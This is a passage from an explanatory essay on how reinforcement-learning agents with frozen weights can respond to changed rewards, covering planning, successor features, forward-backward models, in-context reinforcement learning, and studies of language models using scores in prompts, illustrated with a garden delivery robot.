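Zhao and colleagues start from the vector for an ordinary prompt. Their program compares good attempts with bad ones and works back through the network to calculate how each number in the vector affects the actions. After adjusting the vector, it can collect new attempts and repeat the process.

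Adjusting the vector to imitate only the good attempts lowered success on one task from 42.0% to 18.2%, whereas using the bad attempts as well raised it to 57.2%. The tuned vectors also worked under changed starting conditions and surroundings, where average performance rose by 73.8% for one policy and 36.9% for the other.

For a garden robot with a goal vector, the program would run several trips, score them with the new penalty, and move the vector towards one that produces the long route. The search would use the reward, but the frozen policy would receive only the finished vector. If the owner later cut the penalty to 1, the robot would keep taking the long route until somebody ran the search again. A robot trained with the penalty as an input would switch back to the short route as soon as the owner changed the number.

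A program can also search over an input that originally described a reward. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight Reward Tweaking via Conditional Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for simulated walking robots on rewards whose weights varied by up to 5% or 20%, depending on the robot. The policies received those weights as input. The researchers then froze the policies and used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, to find the input that made each robot travel furthest. With these inputs, the robots travelled further than robots whose policies were trained on the standard reward. The search could try values well outside the training range, where the input no longer described any reward that the policy had trained on. Because the search selected inputs by distance travelled, the best input did not have to describe a reward for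 distance accurately.

Searching for an input can only bring out behaviour that the frozen policy can already produce. On two of the Minecraft tasks, one of the policies never succeeded before or after tuning, and on another its success rate fell from 2.9% to 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues point out that the method needs at least a few successful attempts to learn from. If the delivery robot crossed the flower bed on every trial, whatever its goal vector, the search would have no example of the long route to favour.

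## Can an agent compute new actions directly from a new reward?

A delivery robot that has never taken the long route might still find it on a map. It could work out where each series of steps leads, add up the rewards along the way, and take the route with the highest total. If the owner adds the flower-bed penalty to that calculation, the robot can change its route on the next delivery without any change to its weights or its map.

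### Planning with a new reward function

An agent that plans has a world model, which predicts the result of each action. It also has a planner, a program that tries out sequences of actions in the model and compares their total predicted rewards. The delivery robot's model needs to predict only where each step leads. Engineers can write such a model by hand or train a network to make the predictions.

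Under the old reward, the planner computes a total of 8 for the short route and 6 for the long one. The owner then replaces the planner's reward function. The next search gives 3 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so the robot switches to the long route without any practice trips.

The model must predict whatever the new reward depends on. If it predicted only how many steps remained to the door, the planner could not identify which routes crossed the flowers.

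Planning is slow, so engineers sometimes use a planner to produce examples of good choices and train a network to imitate them, which is called distillation. If they ship only the network, changing the planner's reward function afterwards has no effect on the robot, because the network learned to imitate the choices the planner made under the old reward. To change the robot's route, the engineers would have to run the planner with the new reward and train the network again.

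A planner on board the robot can also depend on the old reward, because many planners look only a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything after that. Suppose the robot looks one step ahead, and its stored values still come from the old reward: 8 at the junction, 9 at the midpoint and 7 after the first step along the paving. At the junction, the search doesn't reach the flower bed, so the short route scores −1 + 9 = 8 and the long route scores −1 + 7 = 6. The robot walks to the midpoint, where the search does include the penalty. Crossing now scores −1 − 5 + 10 = 4, while turning back scores −1 + 8 = 7, so the robot turns back. The scores at the junction are still 8 and 6, so it returns to the midpoint and repeats this loop without ever delivering the parcel.

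So a new reward can make the robot behave worse than if it had ignored the reward. With a search of two or three steps, the long route ties with walking back and forth. The long route scores higher once the search covers four steps, which is enough to reach the door along the paving without using a stored value.

Agents that plan with a learned world model can still adapt poorly when the reward changes. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a model it learns from experience, by changing the reward in one part of a simple task called Mountain Car. MuZero adapted much better than a method without a model, but fell well short of ideal planning. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) used a revised version of the test and found that two other deep learning methods also adapted poorly.

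MuZero learns to predict rewards as well as outcomes, so an engineer cannot just swap in a new reward function. The program needs further training to replace its old predictions, and old experience can interfere with that training. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), DreamerV2 adapted once its store of past experience dropped old records that lay close to new ones. These systems are several years old, so they are weak evidence of how well current planners adapt, but they show that an agent can have a world model and still act on an outdated reward.

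### Successor features

A planner has to search again as the robot moves. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, moved most of this work into training. They describe each step by a list of features, φ, and write the reward as a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

In the garden, the features could count steps, deliveries and crossings of the flower bed. The old reward then has weights w = (−1, 10, 0), and the penalty changes them to (−1, 10, −5).

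Putting this formula into the definition of an action value gives

Q(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ · w + γ φₜ₊₂ · w + γ² φₜ₊₃ · w + …]
= E[φₜ₊₁ + γ φₜ₊₂ + γ² φₜ₊₃ + …] · w
= ψ(s, a) · w

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the expectation. The remaining term, ψ, is the expected total of each feature after taking action a and then following a particular policy. Barreto and colleagues call these totals successor features. An algorithm can learn them with the same kind of update as Q-learning, using the features in place of the reward.

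With no discounting, the robot's successor features at the junction are simple counts:

| Route | Steps | Deliveries | Crossings | Value with no penalty | Value with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 + 10 = 8 | −2 + 10 − 5 = 3 |
| Long | 4 | 1 | 0 | −4 + 10 = 6 | −4 + 10 = 6 |

When the owner changes one weight, the robot multiplies the unchanged counts by the new weights, adds the results, and takes the long route. In the earlier proof, the monitoring software also multiplied fixed counts by a new reward, but only after the trip. This robot does the calculation before it moves and uses the result to choose its route.

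The robot can do this only if its features record crossings. Without them, the short route is (2, 1) and the long route is (4, 1), which doesn't show which one damages the flowers. Collecting new rewards would not fix this. Suppose the robot makes one trip on each route under the penalty and fits its two weights to the rewards it receives. Ordinary steps still earn −1. The final step earns 4 across the flowers and 9 on the paving. Both final steps have the same features, so the best fit is the average, 6.5, which makes a delivery worth 7.5 instead of 10. The short route now scores 5.5 and the long route 3.5, so the robot keeps crossing the flowers.

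*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the method's performance guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly. Such a guarantee can limit how much reward the robot loses, but it does not add the missing count to the features.

### Choosing among several old policies

Successor features predict what will happen if the robot takes an action and then follows an old policy. These predictions can mislead the robot when the new reward requires different actions later in the trip.

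Suppose the robot starts at the midpoint with the penalty at 5. Crossing has counts of (1, 1, 1) and is worth 4. If the robot has stored successor features only for its old policy, it predicts that after turning back it would take the short route again, which gives (3, 1, 1) and a value of 2, so it crosses. If it has also stored the successor features of a policy that always takes the paving from the junction, turning back under that policy gives (5, 1, 0) and a value of 5, so it turns back.

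Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalized policy improvement. For each available action, the robot calculates a value under every stored policy and keeps the highest. It then takes the action with the highest result:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

If the predictions are exact, the resulting policy provably does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. It can do better than all of them because it can use the predictions for one policy in some states and for another policy in others. Errors in the predictions weaken the guarantee.

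A second theorem limits how far the robot can fall short of the best possible policy. The limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the robot has already learned a good policy. This matches the intuition that a robot should do well on a task similar to one it has solved, but the limit can be very loose. With a discount rate of 0.9, the theorem allows a robot that has learned only the original task to fall short by up to about 173, in a garden where no trip earns more than 10.

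A route that none of the stored policies follows may look worthless, because the predictions assume the robot will leave it at the next step. The agent's performance therefore depends heavily on which policies are stored. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) later studied how to build a good set.

Barreto and colleagues tried the method on a simulated arm that had to reach 12 targets but trained on only four of them. As training went on, the arm also improved at reaching the other eight, for which it had no dedicated policies. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied the information needed to compute the new rewards. In another experiment, an agent collected objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. It earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies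 without successor features. The agent kept learning throughout, so the result does not show how well it would have done using only the stored predictions.

### Forward-backward representations

Somebody has to choose the features or arrange for the agent to learn them from rewards. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, developed a way to learn them from experience that contains no rewards at all. Their method trains two functions, usually neural networks:

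- **The backward function, B,** turns a state and action into a list of numbers.
- **The forward function, F,** turns the current state, an action and a policy's code, z, into another list of the same length.

Training adjusts the two lists so that their dot product, F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′), predicts how often the robot will later take action a′ in state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The prediction is relative to how common the pair (s′, a′) is in the training data, and visits further in the future count less.

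An action value is the sum of these predicted visits, each multiplied by its reward. The lists allow a program to split the calculation in two:

z = E[r(s′, a′) B(s′, a′)]
Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

The expectation in the first line is an average over the training data and does not depend on where the robot is now, so a program can calculate it once, when the owner supplies a reward. The robot then uses z as its policy's code and takes the action with the highest Q. Touati and Ollivier proved that this policy is optimal for the reward if F and B are exact.

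The formula for z also shows what an added reward does. If p is the proportion of steps in the training data that cross the flower bed, then

z_new = z_old − 5p · B(crossing)

The penalty shifts the policy's input, z. If the program estimates z by averaging over a sample of stored steps and none of them crosses the bed, the average doesn't include the penalty, so the input and the route stay the same.

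Touati and Ollivier tested a very similar change. They trained agents without rewards in mazes and the video game Ms. Pac-Man, then chose a target and some forbidden positions, and subtracted a multiple of the forbidden positions' B from the target's B. In their examples, the agents avoided the forbidden positions and reached the target. They did not report success rates for this test, so we can't tell from it how often the method works.

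The main limit is the length of the lists. The garden has only seven possible steps, so lists of seven numbers could represent every reward exactly. A robot with a camera can meet too many situations for this, so its shorter lists have to leave something out. Touati and Ollivier warn that "any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0". They also found that short lists blur the reward across nearby places. In one maze, an agent with lists of 25 numbers often stopped beside its goal. A garden robot with the same problem might also treat the paving next to the flowers as forbidden.

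*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that whenever the lists are too short, the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. The paper also identifies a problem in training. The policy depends on F, but F has to predict the results of following that policy, so a change in either one changes what the other should be. The standard proof that such learning settles on a correct answer does not apply.

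They therefore tried a simpler version, which learns F and B for one fixed policy and then chooses the best next action under the new reward. It has the same limitation as the delivery robot with only one stored policy, which crossed the flowers from the midpoint because its predictions assumed it would return to its old policy afterward. The simpler version gives up the theoretical promise of an optimal policy for every reward, but it performed 24% better on average than the full version across ten simulated control domains. This suggests that the difficulty of training the full version can hurt performance more than the simplification does.

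### Prompting a humanoid with a reward

Researchers have used forward-backward methods to build behavioural foundation models. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) traces the term to earlier work on policies that could imitate many behaviours from a few demonstrations. An operator can prompt such a model with a reward, a target pose or a recorded movement, without retraining it.

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body. They gave it about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings and let it practise in the simulator without a task reward. They then tested it on 45 reward functions for actions such as jumping and moving forward.

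For each reward, the program scored stored body positions, averaged them into z, and ran the policy with that input. Scoring took about 7 seconds, calculating z about 3, and running the policy about 2. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate policy from scratch for each reward with a standard algorithm, TD3:

| Method | What happens for each new reward | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Trains a new policy | 249.7 |
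| Planning with the real simulator | Searches at every step | 178.5 |
| Meta Motivo | Calculates a new z | 151.7 |

Meta Motivo averaged 61% of TD3's score, and a larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72%. The planner did better than the original model, but it needed at least 30 minutes to produce 10 seconds of movement. It also had the advantage of testing its actions in the simulator itself, and it performed poorly when given a learned world model instead.

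The lower returns partly reflect the researchers' choice to train the policy to balance the reward described by z against a second score for resembling the human recordings. Setting a new z does not remove the tendencies this training produced. Fifty people compared clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 and judged the two about equally successful at the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%.

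Meta Motivo struggled with movements on the ground, which were very different from those in its recordings, and it sometimes fell or stood unnaturally. It also senses only its own body, so it cannot navigate or handle objects. A penalty for stepping on flowers would be useless because its observations would not show where the flowers were.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained a single policy in simulation, varying the robot's mass, friction and sensor noise so that the policy would cope with real conditions, and then prompted the finished policy with rewards. The robot walked at requested speeds, raised its arms, sat and crouched. Adding two rewards could combine the behaviours, so that the robot walked backwards with its arms raised. The team presented these real-world results as demonstrations and did not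 measure success rates.

Li and colleagues found in simulation that rewards were the hardest kind of prompt. They compared the policy with an idealized version that had full information about its body and trained without the variations. The deployable policy was 2.5% worse at following movements, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at earning rewards. For one of the two rewards they examined closely, a few runs scored very badly. They suspect the cause is the calculation of z, which uses a small random sample of stored states, so the same reward can produce a different input each time. An operator might therefore enter a sensible reward and get poor behaviour because of an unlucky sample.

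When the first z was not good enough, the researchers could also search for a better one. With 4 kg attached to its body, the robot lost its balance on one leg and hit something within 5 seconds. After the search, it balanced for more than 15 seconds with the same network weights.

### What stayed frozen

All of these agents can respond to a new reward without further training, but in each case something other than the weights has to change:

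| Agent | What stays fixed | What changes with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a complete search | World model and search program | The function that scores predicted steps |
| Successor features | Predicted counts for each stored policy | The weights, w |
| Forward-backward model | F, B and any separate policy network | The policy's input, z |

The earlier proof wrote the policy as π(a | s, θ), which does not take the reward as an input. An agent that uses successor features instead has a policy π(a | s, θ, w), where w is the vector of reward weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) defines the policy this way, as a function of both the state and the reward weights. Changing w can change the probability of an action even when θ stays the same, so the proof's assumption about action selection no longer holds.

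The humanoid models are closer to the reward-conditioned policies of Nauman and colleagues, because a trained network takes z as input and produces the movement. However, the designers of the humanoid models did not have to list the rewards in advance to train the network to use z.

The new reward still has to reach the part of the agent that uses it. If the owner adds the penalty only to the monitoring software, the planner continues to search with the old reward function, the weight on crossings stays at 0, and no program recalculates z. All of these robots would still take the short route.

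## Can a frozen network learn from the rewards it observes?

Suppose the monitoring software now sends the robot its score after every delivery. Nobody has described the penalty to the robot, but its network's input now includes the fact that the last trip took the short route and earned 3. Given that input, the network could choose the long route, even though its weights and its view of the junction are the same as before.

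The earlier proof doesn't rule out learning from observed rewards, because it assumed that an added reward leaves the robot's memory unchanged. A policy with a memory has the form π(a | s, m, θ), where m holds past actions and rewards and θ is the frozen weights. Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when the agent's choices improve as m fills up. In a language model, m is the text in the prompt, and in a recurrent network, it is the list of numbers the network carries from each step to the next.

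A frozen network can learn from stored scores only if training has produced weights that turn a low score into a different choice. Adding a penalty field to the input was not enough for the same reason.

### The junction as a two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit is a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs. The junction is a two-armed bandit if we treat each delivery as a single choice of route. Suppose crossing the flower bed carries a penalty of 5 in half of all gardens and no penalty in the rest. The robot makes ten deliveries in each garden and cannot see which kind it is in.

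| Policy | Total without penalty | Total with penalty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Always take the long route | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Try the short route once and keep it only if it scores 8 | 80 | 57 | 68.5 |
| Read the penalty from an input | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The policy in the third row needs a memory, and it does almost as well as a robot that can read the penalty. It takes the short route on the first trip, even though that route earns 5.5 on average and the long route earns 6, because the robot can use the score from that trip to choose its route on the other nine.

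Duan and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Jane Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained recurrent networks to adapt in this way. In outline, training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a new task, such as a new garden, and clears the network's memory.
2. The network acts for several episodes. At each step, its input includes its previous action and the reward that followed.
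3. The memory carries over from one episode to the next.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the weights to raise the total return over all the episodes in the task.

RL² is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, or learning how to learn from reward. Its name refers to two learning processes, one inside the other. The slow one changes the weights over many tasks, while the fast one changes only the memory, within a single task. The fast process continues after the developers freeze the weights.

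The fourth step makes exploration worthwhile because the algorithm updates the weights for the robot's first choice in a garden using the return from all ten deliveries. Once the network has learned to respond to a score of 3, starting with the short route earns 68.5 on average, compared with 60 for always taking the long route. If the algorithm credited each choice only with the score from that delivery, the robot would learn never to try the short route.

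The network learns what a score means by training in many gardens where the same action earns different scores. As with the penalty field, without that variation it would not learn how to respond to a score of 3.

### What changes while the weights stay fixed

Rewards are often noisy, so one trial may not be enough. Suppose the sensor that applies the penalty is unreliable. It penalizes the robot on 80% of crossings in gardens with the penalty and, because of a fault, on 20% of crossings in gardens without it. A crossing still scores either 3 or 8, but the robot can no longer tell from a single score which kind of garden it is in.

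A network could handle this by keeping a running number, h, in its memory. The number starts at 0 and changes by a fixed rule:

after a short trip that scores 3: h ← h + 1.39
after a short trip that scores 8: h ← h − 1.39
after a long trip: h stays the same

The step is the logarithm of 4, because a charge is four times as likely in a garden with the penalty. This makes h the log-odds that the garden has one, and the network can turn it into an expected score for the short route:

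| Scores so far | h | Probability of a penalty | Expected score, short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | −1.39 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| 8, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 8, 3, 3 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The rule for updating h is fixed, so the weights that implement it can stay frozen while the robot's choices change. When the odds are even, the robot should still try the short route if at least four deliveries remain, because what it learns is worth more than the half point it gives up. When the probability of a penalty reaches 0.8, it should switch to the long route. To earn the best average score, a trained network needs something with a similar effect to h, though not necessarily a number that works exactly like it.

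With this kind of learning, a robot can be slow to respond to an added reward. Suppose the robot crosses the flowers three times without a penalty, which lowers h to −4.16. If the owner then adds a penalty for every crossing, the robot crosses four more times before h reaches 1.39 and it switches to the long route. If the penalty had been there from the start, one penalized crossing would have been enough. If the owner later removes the penalty, the robot will not detect the change, because it gets no evidence about crossings on the long route.

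The delay comes from training in gardens where the penalty never changed, so old scores were as informative as new ones. Developers could train the network in gardens where the penalty comes and goes, which would favour giving old scores less weight. A penalty as large as 500 would produce a score far below any in training, so the network's response would be hard to predict.

### Training a network to imitate a learner

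*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin et al., 2022) describes another way to produce a network that learns from rewards in its memory. The researchers ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded its attempts, from the poor early ones to the good later ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the actions, observations and rewards before it.

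A record of a Q-learning robot in one garden might begin with random trips and end with the best route repeated. The best route might be different in another garden, so the transformer has to use the earlier scores to predict the late actions in both records. When the developers later put the transformer in a new garden, it predicts what an improving robot would do next, and the robot carries out the prediction. The method resembles Decision Transformer, but the records span many episodes and the operator does not enter a target return.

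Laskin and colleagues tested the network on bandits whose best options were the opposite of those in training, and its choices still improved as its context grew. If it had only memorized which options were good, it would have kept choosing the wrong ones. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) describes this method's success as unsurprising, because the training data showed the network how a learning algorithm behaves. It describes the RL² results as more surprising, because RL² training only rewarded good actions.

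A network trained to imitate a learner may not improve steadily. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the returns of networks trained by algorithm distillation could fall sharply during a test. They suspect that the network relies too heavily on the returns of a few recent episodes, which depend partly on luck. To address this, they also trained the network to predict its expected return and added that prediction to the context beside each reward.

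On one type of maze-like task, this raised the average return from 0.865 to 0.902 over 20 unseen tasks, and their measure of instability fell from 15.8% to 13.2%. The gains are small compared with the variation between tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain them by comparing changes in the context to REINFORCE updates, though they call this a working interpretation and do not claim the two are formally equivalent.

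### How a forward pass can contain a learning algorithm

Mathematical work has since shown how one such algorithm can fit inside a transformer. The algorithm is temporal difference learning, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of each place under a fixed policy. Wang and colleagues build on an earlier proof that, with particular weights, each layer of a simplified transformer carries out one round of it:

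w ← w + Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ + γ w·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ) φᵢ

Here φᵢ is a list of numbers identifying the place at step i, w·φᵢ is the current estimate of its value, and the sum runs over all the steps in the context. The numbers in w exist only during the calculation and start at zero each time, unlike the network's weights.

Suppose the context describes one trip along the short route, and γ is 1 as before. The step to the midpoint earned −1, and the step across the flower bed earned 9, or 4 with the penalty. The layers then produce these values:

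| | Junction, no penalty | Midpoint, no penalty | Junction, penalty of 5 | Midpoint, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | −1 | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| After layer 2 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The same two layers give the junction a value of 8 or 3, depending only on the rewards in the context. Longer routes need more layers, because the value of the delivery moves back one step per layer. Wang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as the discount rate γ raised to the number of layers. With γ = 0.9 and 30 layers, the prediction is off by at most about 4% of the largest value in the task.

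This explains how a frozen network could learn from rewards, but not why training would find the right weights. Wang and colleagues prove that, as the number of layers grows, these weights become a global minimizer of the size of the average update, which they use as a measure of training error. Training that reaches these weights therefore doesn't tend, on average, to leave them. The proof does not show that training always reaches them, or that no other weights do equally well.

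In 20 training runs, each on 20,000 randomly generated tasks, 30-layer networks learned roughly the predicted weights. When a second version of the training used full returns instead of temporal differences, the network still learned to carry out temporal difference learning, so it had not simply copied the rule that trained it.

The simplified transformer lacks the softmax step that real ones use to set how much attention each item in the context gets. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the results to transformers with softmax. In this version, each layer updates the value of a place using all the steps in the context, giving more weight to steps that began in similar places. The guarantee that the error shrinks requires a strong condition. With a discount rate of 0.9, more than 95% of the attention for each place must go to steps that began there.

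Both proofs cover only value prediction under a fixed policy. To choose a route, the robot would also have to compare the values of different actions and decide when to explore.

### A policy that sees only rewards

In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) tested how much a network can do with rewards alone by training recurrent policies whose only inputs were past rewards and actions, with no camera images or position readings. Suppose a robot on a line receives a reward equal to minus its distance from a target. If it gets −3, moves right, and then gets −2, it can tell from the two rewards that it is moving toward the target.

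The policies earned 95% as much reward as policies with full information when moving a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% in a car-racing game. They ignored the image, so they could also drive when the researchers replaced the game's flat, top-down view with a three-dimensional one. The same racing policy steered a simulated mobile robot along corridors in scans of real buildings. Byrd and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot.

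The method depends on dense rewards, meaning rewards that carry useful information at nearly every step. The racing game's original reward was too sparse, so the researchers replaced it with one based on the car's heading and its distance from the next waypoint. The delivery robot's reward would not work either, because every step before the last earns −1 on both routes. The robot could not use these rewards to tell where it was.

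Even a dense reward is only one number, so the robot has to make several moves to work out its position. In a one-dimensional version of the target task, the reward-only policy earned 98.7% of the possible reward. With six dimensions, it earned 57.2%, while a policy that could see its position earned 99.1%. Training also needed an expert policy with full information, especially in the racing game, where leaving the track ended the episode.

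These experiments show that a frozen network can base its actions on the rewards it observes, but not that it can adapt to a new reward function, because Byrd and colleagues kept the reward function the same throughout. The racing policy had learned that a falling reward means the car is leaving the track. If the owner added a penalty for using too much fuel, the reward would fall while the car was on course, and the policy might steer away from the middle of the road. To respond correctly to the new penalty, the policy would need training in which rewards fell for different reasons.

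### Do language models learn from scores in a prompt?

Developers train most language models to predict text, follow instructions and solve problems. Few train them explicitly on long series of attempts with a score after each one, as in RL². The models may still have learned to use feedback in a similar way, since their training text contains many examples of people trying things and reporting the results.

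*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) claims that language models can do reinforcement learning in context without special training. The paper's program prompts a model to attempt a task, scores the attempt, and adds both the attempt and the score to the next prompt. In the main version, the program alternates between prompting for a response unlike any earlier one and prompting for a response that will score higher.

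One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 attempted 100 problems up to 50 times each. The same model, with a different prompt, supplied the rewards by rating whether each step could still lead to 24. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Attempts and scores in the prompt | 90% |
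| Best of many independent attempts | 49% |
| Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its answer | 47% |
| Reflexion, in which the model writes notes on what went wrong | 44% |

On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, the method reached an average best score of 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine. But on one set of competition mathematics problems, a reasoning model solved 83% with Self-Refine and 80% with the method's scores.

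These comparisons show that the whole method works, but the prompt contains earlier attempts and instructions as well as scores. A model can avoid repeating attempts that are in its prompt, which it cannot do when it makes each attempt independently. To isolate the effect of the scores, Song and colleagues set them all to zero, and performance fell. This supports their claim, though zeros also indicate that every attempt failed. Performance also fell when they removed the scores and asked only for new responses, but that test changed the instructions too.

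Their best evidence comes from a task where the model could not already know the answer. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that the model reproduced. After 200 rounds, it reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. This measure does not penalize extra words, so the model could have raised its score partly by writing longer abstracts. Writing more would still be a response to the scores, but a simpler one than working out what the paper said.

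Song and colleagues also studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier text to use, in Qwen3-32B while varying only the scores in its prompt. In 29% of the heads they examined, attention to an attempt varied with its score, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The network therefore processes the scores, but we can't tell from this how much they affect its answers.

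### What happens when the scores are wrong

If a model learns from scores, false scores should mislead it. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by giving models earlier attempts at a task with true scores, flipped scores that labelled the best attempts as the worst, random scores, or no scores.

In their first experiment, the model Qwen-3.5-9B built up a memory of its own attempts at two sets of programming problems and at ScienceWorld. It did better with this memory than without it, reproducing the basic improvement that Song and colleagues reported. But it improved almost as much with flipped scores, and about as much with random scores or none. The differences between true and random scores, and between true scores and none, were too small to distinguish from chance. A modest benefit from true scores is still possible, since on one set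 of programming problems the data are consistent with their raising performance by as much as 13 percentage points over no scores, or lowering it by about 6.

The second experiment covered six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each problem, Kwon and colleagues fixed five earlier attempts and changed only the scores beside them. They then sorted the 360 combinations of a problem and a model into three groups:

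| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The attempts with true scores did not help | 213 (59.2%) |
| They helped, but random or flipped scores did at least as well | 133 (36.9%) |
| They helped, and true scores beat both random and flipped scores | 14 (3.9%) |

The figure of 14 in 360 is less decisive than it sounds, because the rule behind it is crude. The rule requires no minimum difference or significance test, so a tiny advantage for true scores counts as much as a large one. A tie counts against true scores. The total also includes 213 combinations with no improvement to explain. Among the 147 that improved, the share is 9.5%.

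Even that share is oddly low. If the scores had no effect and ties never happened, true scores would beat the other two by luck in at least a third of the improved combinations, or about 49. Frequent ties would explain the difference. If a model solves a problem every time under all three conditions, the scores can't improve its results, but under the rule this tie is treated as evidence that the model ignores them. When the memory built up over time, half of the improvements on one set of programming problems met the rule for depending on reward. So 3.9% is a poor estimate of how much scores matter.

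Kwon and colleagues' third experiment gives a better measure. They calculated how likely Qwen-3.5-9B was to reproduce one of ten attempts in its memory, and how much this changed when they removed the attempt or altered its score. Showing the model its worst attempt, without a score, raised that attempt's log-probability by 0.416 per token (a word or part of a word), making each token about 52% more likely on average. Falsely labelling the attempt as the best raised the log-probability by another 0.058 per token, or 14% of the effect of showing it.

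That 14% compares a false high score with no score. The attempt's true low score reduced the effect to 0.360. Changing the score from worst to best therefore raised the effect by 0.114, which is 27% of the effect of showing the attempt without a score. Flipping every score in the memory had a slightly larger effect than flipping one. By any of these measures, the score moved the model in the expected direction, but much less than the attempt itself did.

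Other changes to the prompt had larger effects. With true scores, the model reproduced its best attempt in 3.0% of its answers. When Kwon and colleagues moved that attempt to the end of the memory, it did so in more than 13%. Attempts with their lines of code shuffled helped about as much as intact ones, while attempts at a different problem made performance worse.

Suppose a language model drives the delivery robot, and its prompt lists nine trips on the short route that scored 3 and one on the long route that scored 6. A person who compared the scores would take the long route. A model like the one Kwon and colleagues tested might take the short route again because most of the examples do. The owner could have a program keep only the highest-scoring trips in the list. The program would use the scores to choose the examples, so the model would not need to interpret them. In the programming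 tests, keeping the highest-scoring attempts worked better than keeping the lowest-scoring ones.

### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies found that models improve when they can see earlier attempts. They reached different conclusions about whether the scores cause the improvement, and differences between the experiments could explain this.

Song and colleagues used larger models for most of their tests and told them to aim for higher rewards. Kwon and colleagues listed the scores in their programming prompts but did not tell the model to aim for a high one. Their ScienceWorld prompt did say to imitate high-scoring attempts, and true scores still made little difference. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "partial success", false labels did more harm than false numbers had, which suggests that the model understood the words better than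 the numbers.

Letting the model think before it answers may also help. When Kwon and colleagues had Qwen-3.5-9B write a short thought first, it reproduced its best attempt 5.7% of the time and its worst 1.3%. Without the thought, the figures were 3.0% and 2.5%. Some of this change could come from the model judging the code for itself rather than from the scores. The experiment could not rule this out because it did not include a version with thoughts but no scores.

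Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context, so their results do not count against RL² or algorithm distillation. For ordinary language models, the results give good reason to doubt that improvement over repeated attempts shows learning from reward. The abstract-writing results are harder to explain without such learning. Repeating that test with flipped and random scores would help settle the disagreement.

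### Promised rewards, observed scores and instructions

People also put rewards into prompts by promising them. A user might offer a language model a tip for a good answer or threaten it with punishment for a bad one. Nobody pays the tip, and even if someone did, the payment would not change the model's weights, so the promise can affect the answer only as text in the prompt.

In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested this practice by adding tips and threats to difficult multiple-choice questions. These additions generally had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy on individual questions sometimes rose or fell considerably, but the direction was hard to predict. The result applies to questions on which the model had no obvious reason to hold back, and it does not show what happens when a promise names a particular behaviour.

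The distinction matters for the garden owner, who could put any of these lines in the robot's prompt:

| Text in the prompt | What it tells the model about the flowers |
|---|---|
| "You will receive a large tip for a good delivery." | Nothing |
| "Last trip: short route. Score: 3." | The trip scored 3, for an unstated reason |
| "Crossing the flower bed costs 5 points." | What to avoid, and how much it matters |
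| "Do not cross the flower bed." | What to avoid |

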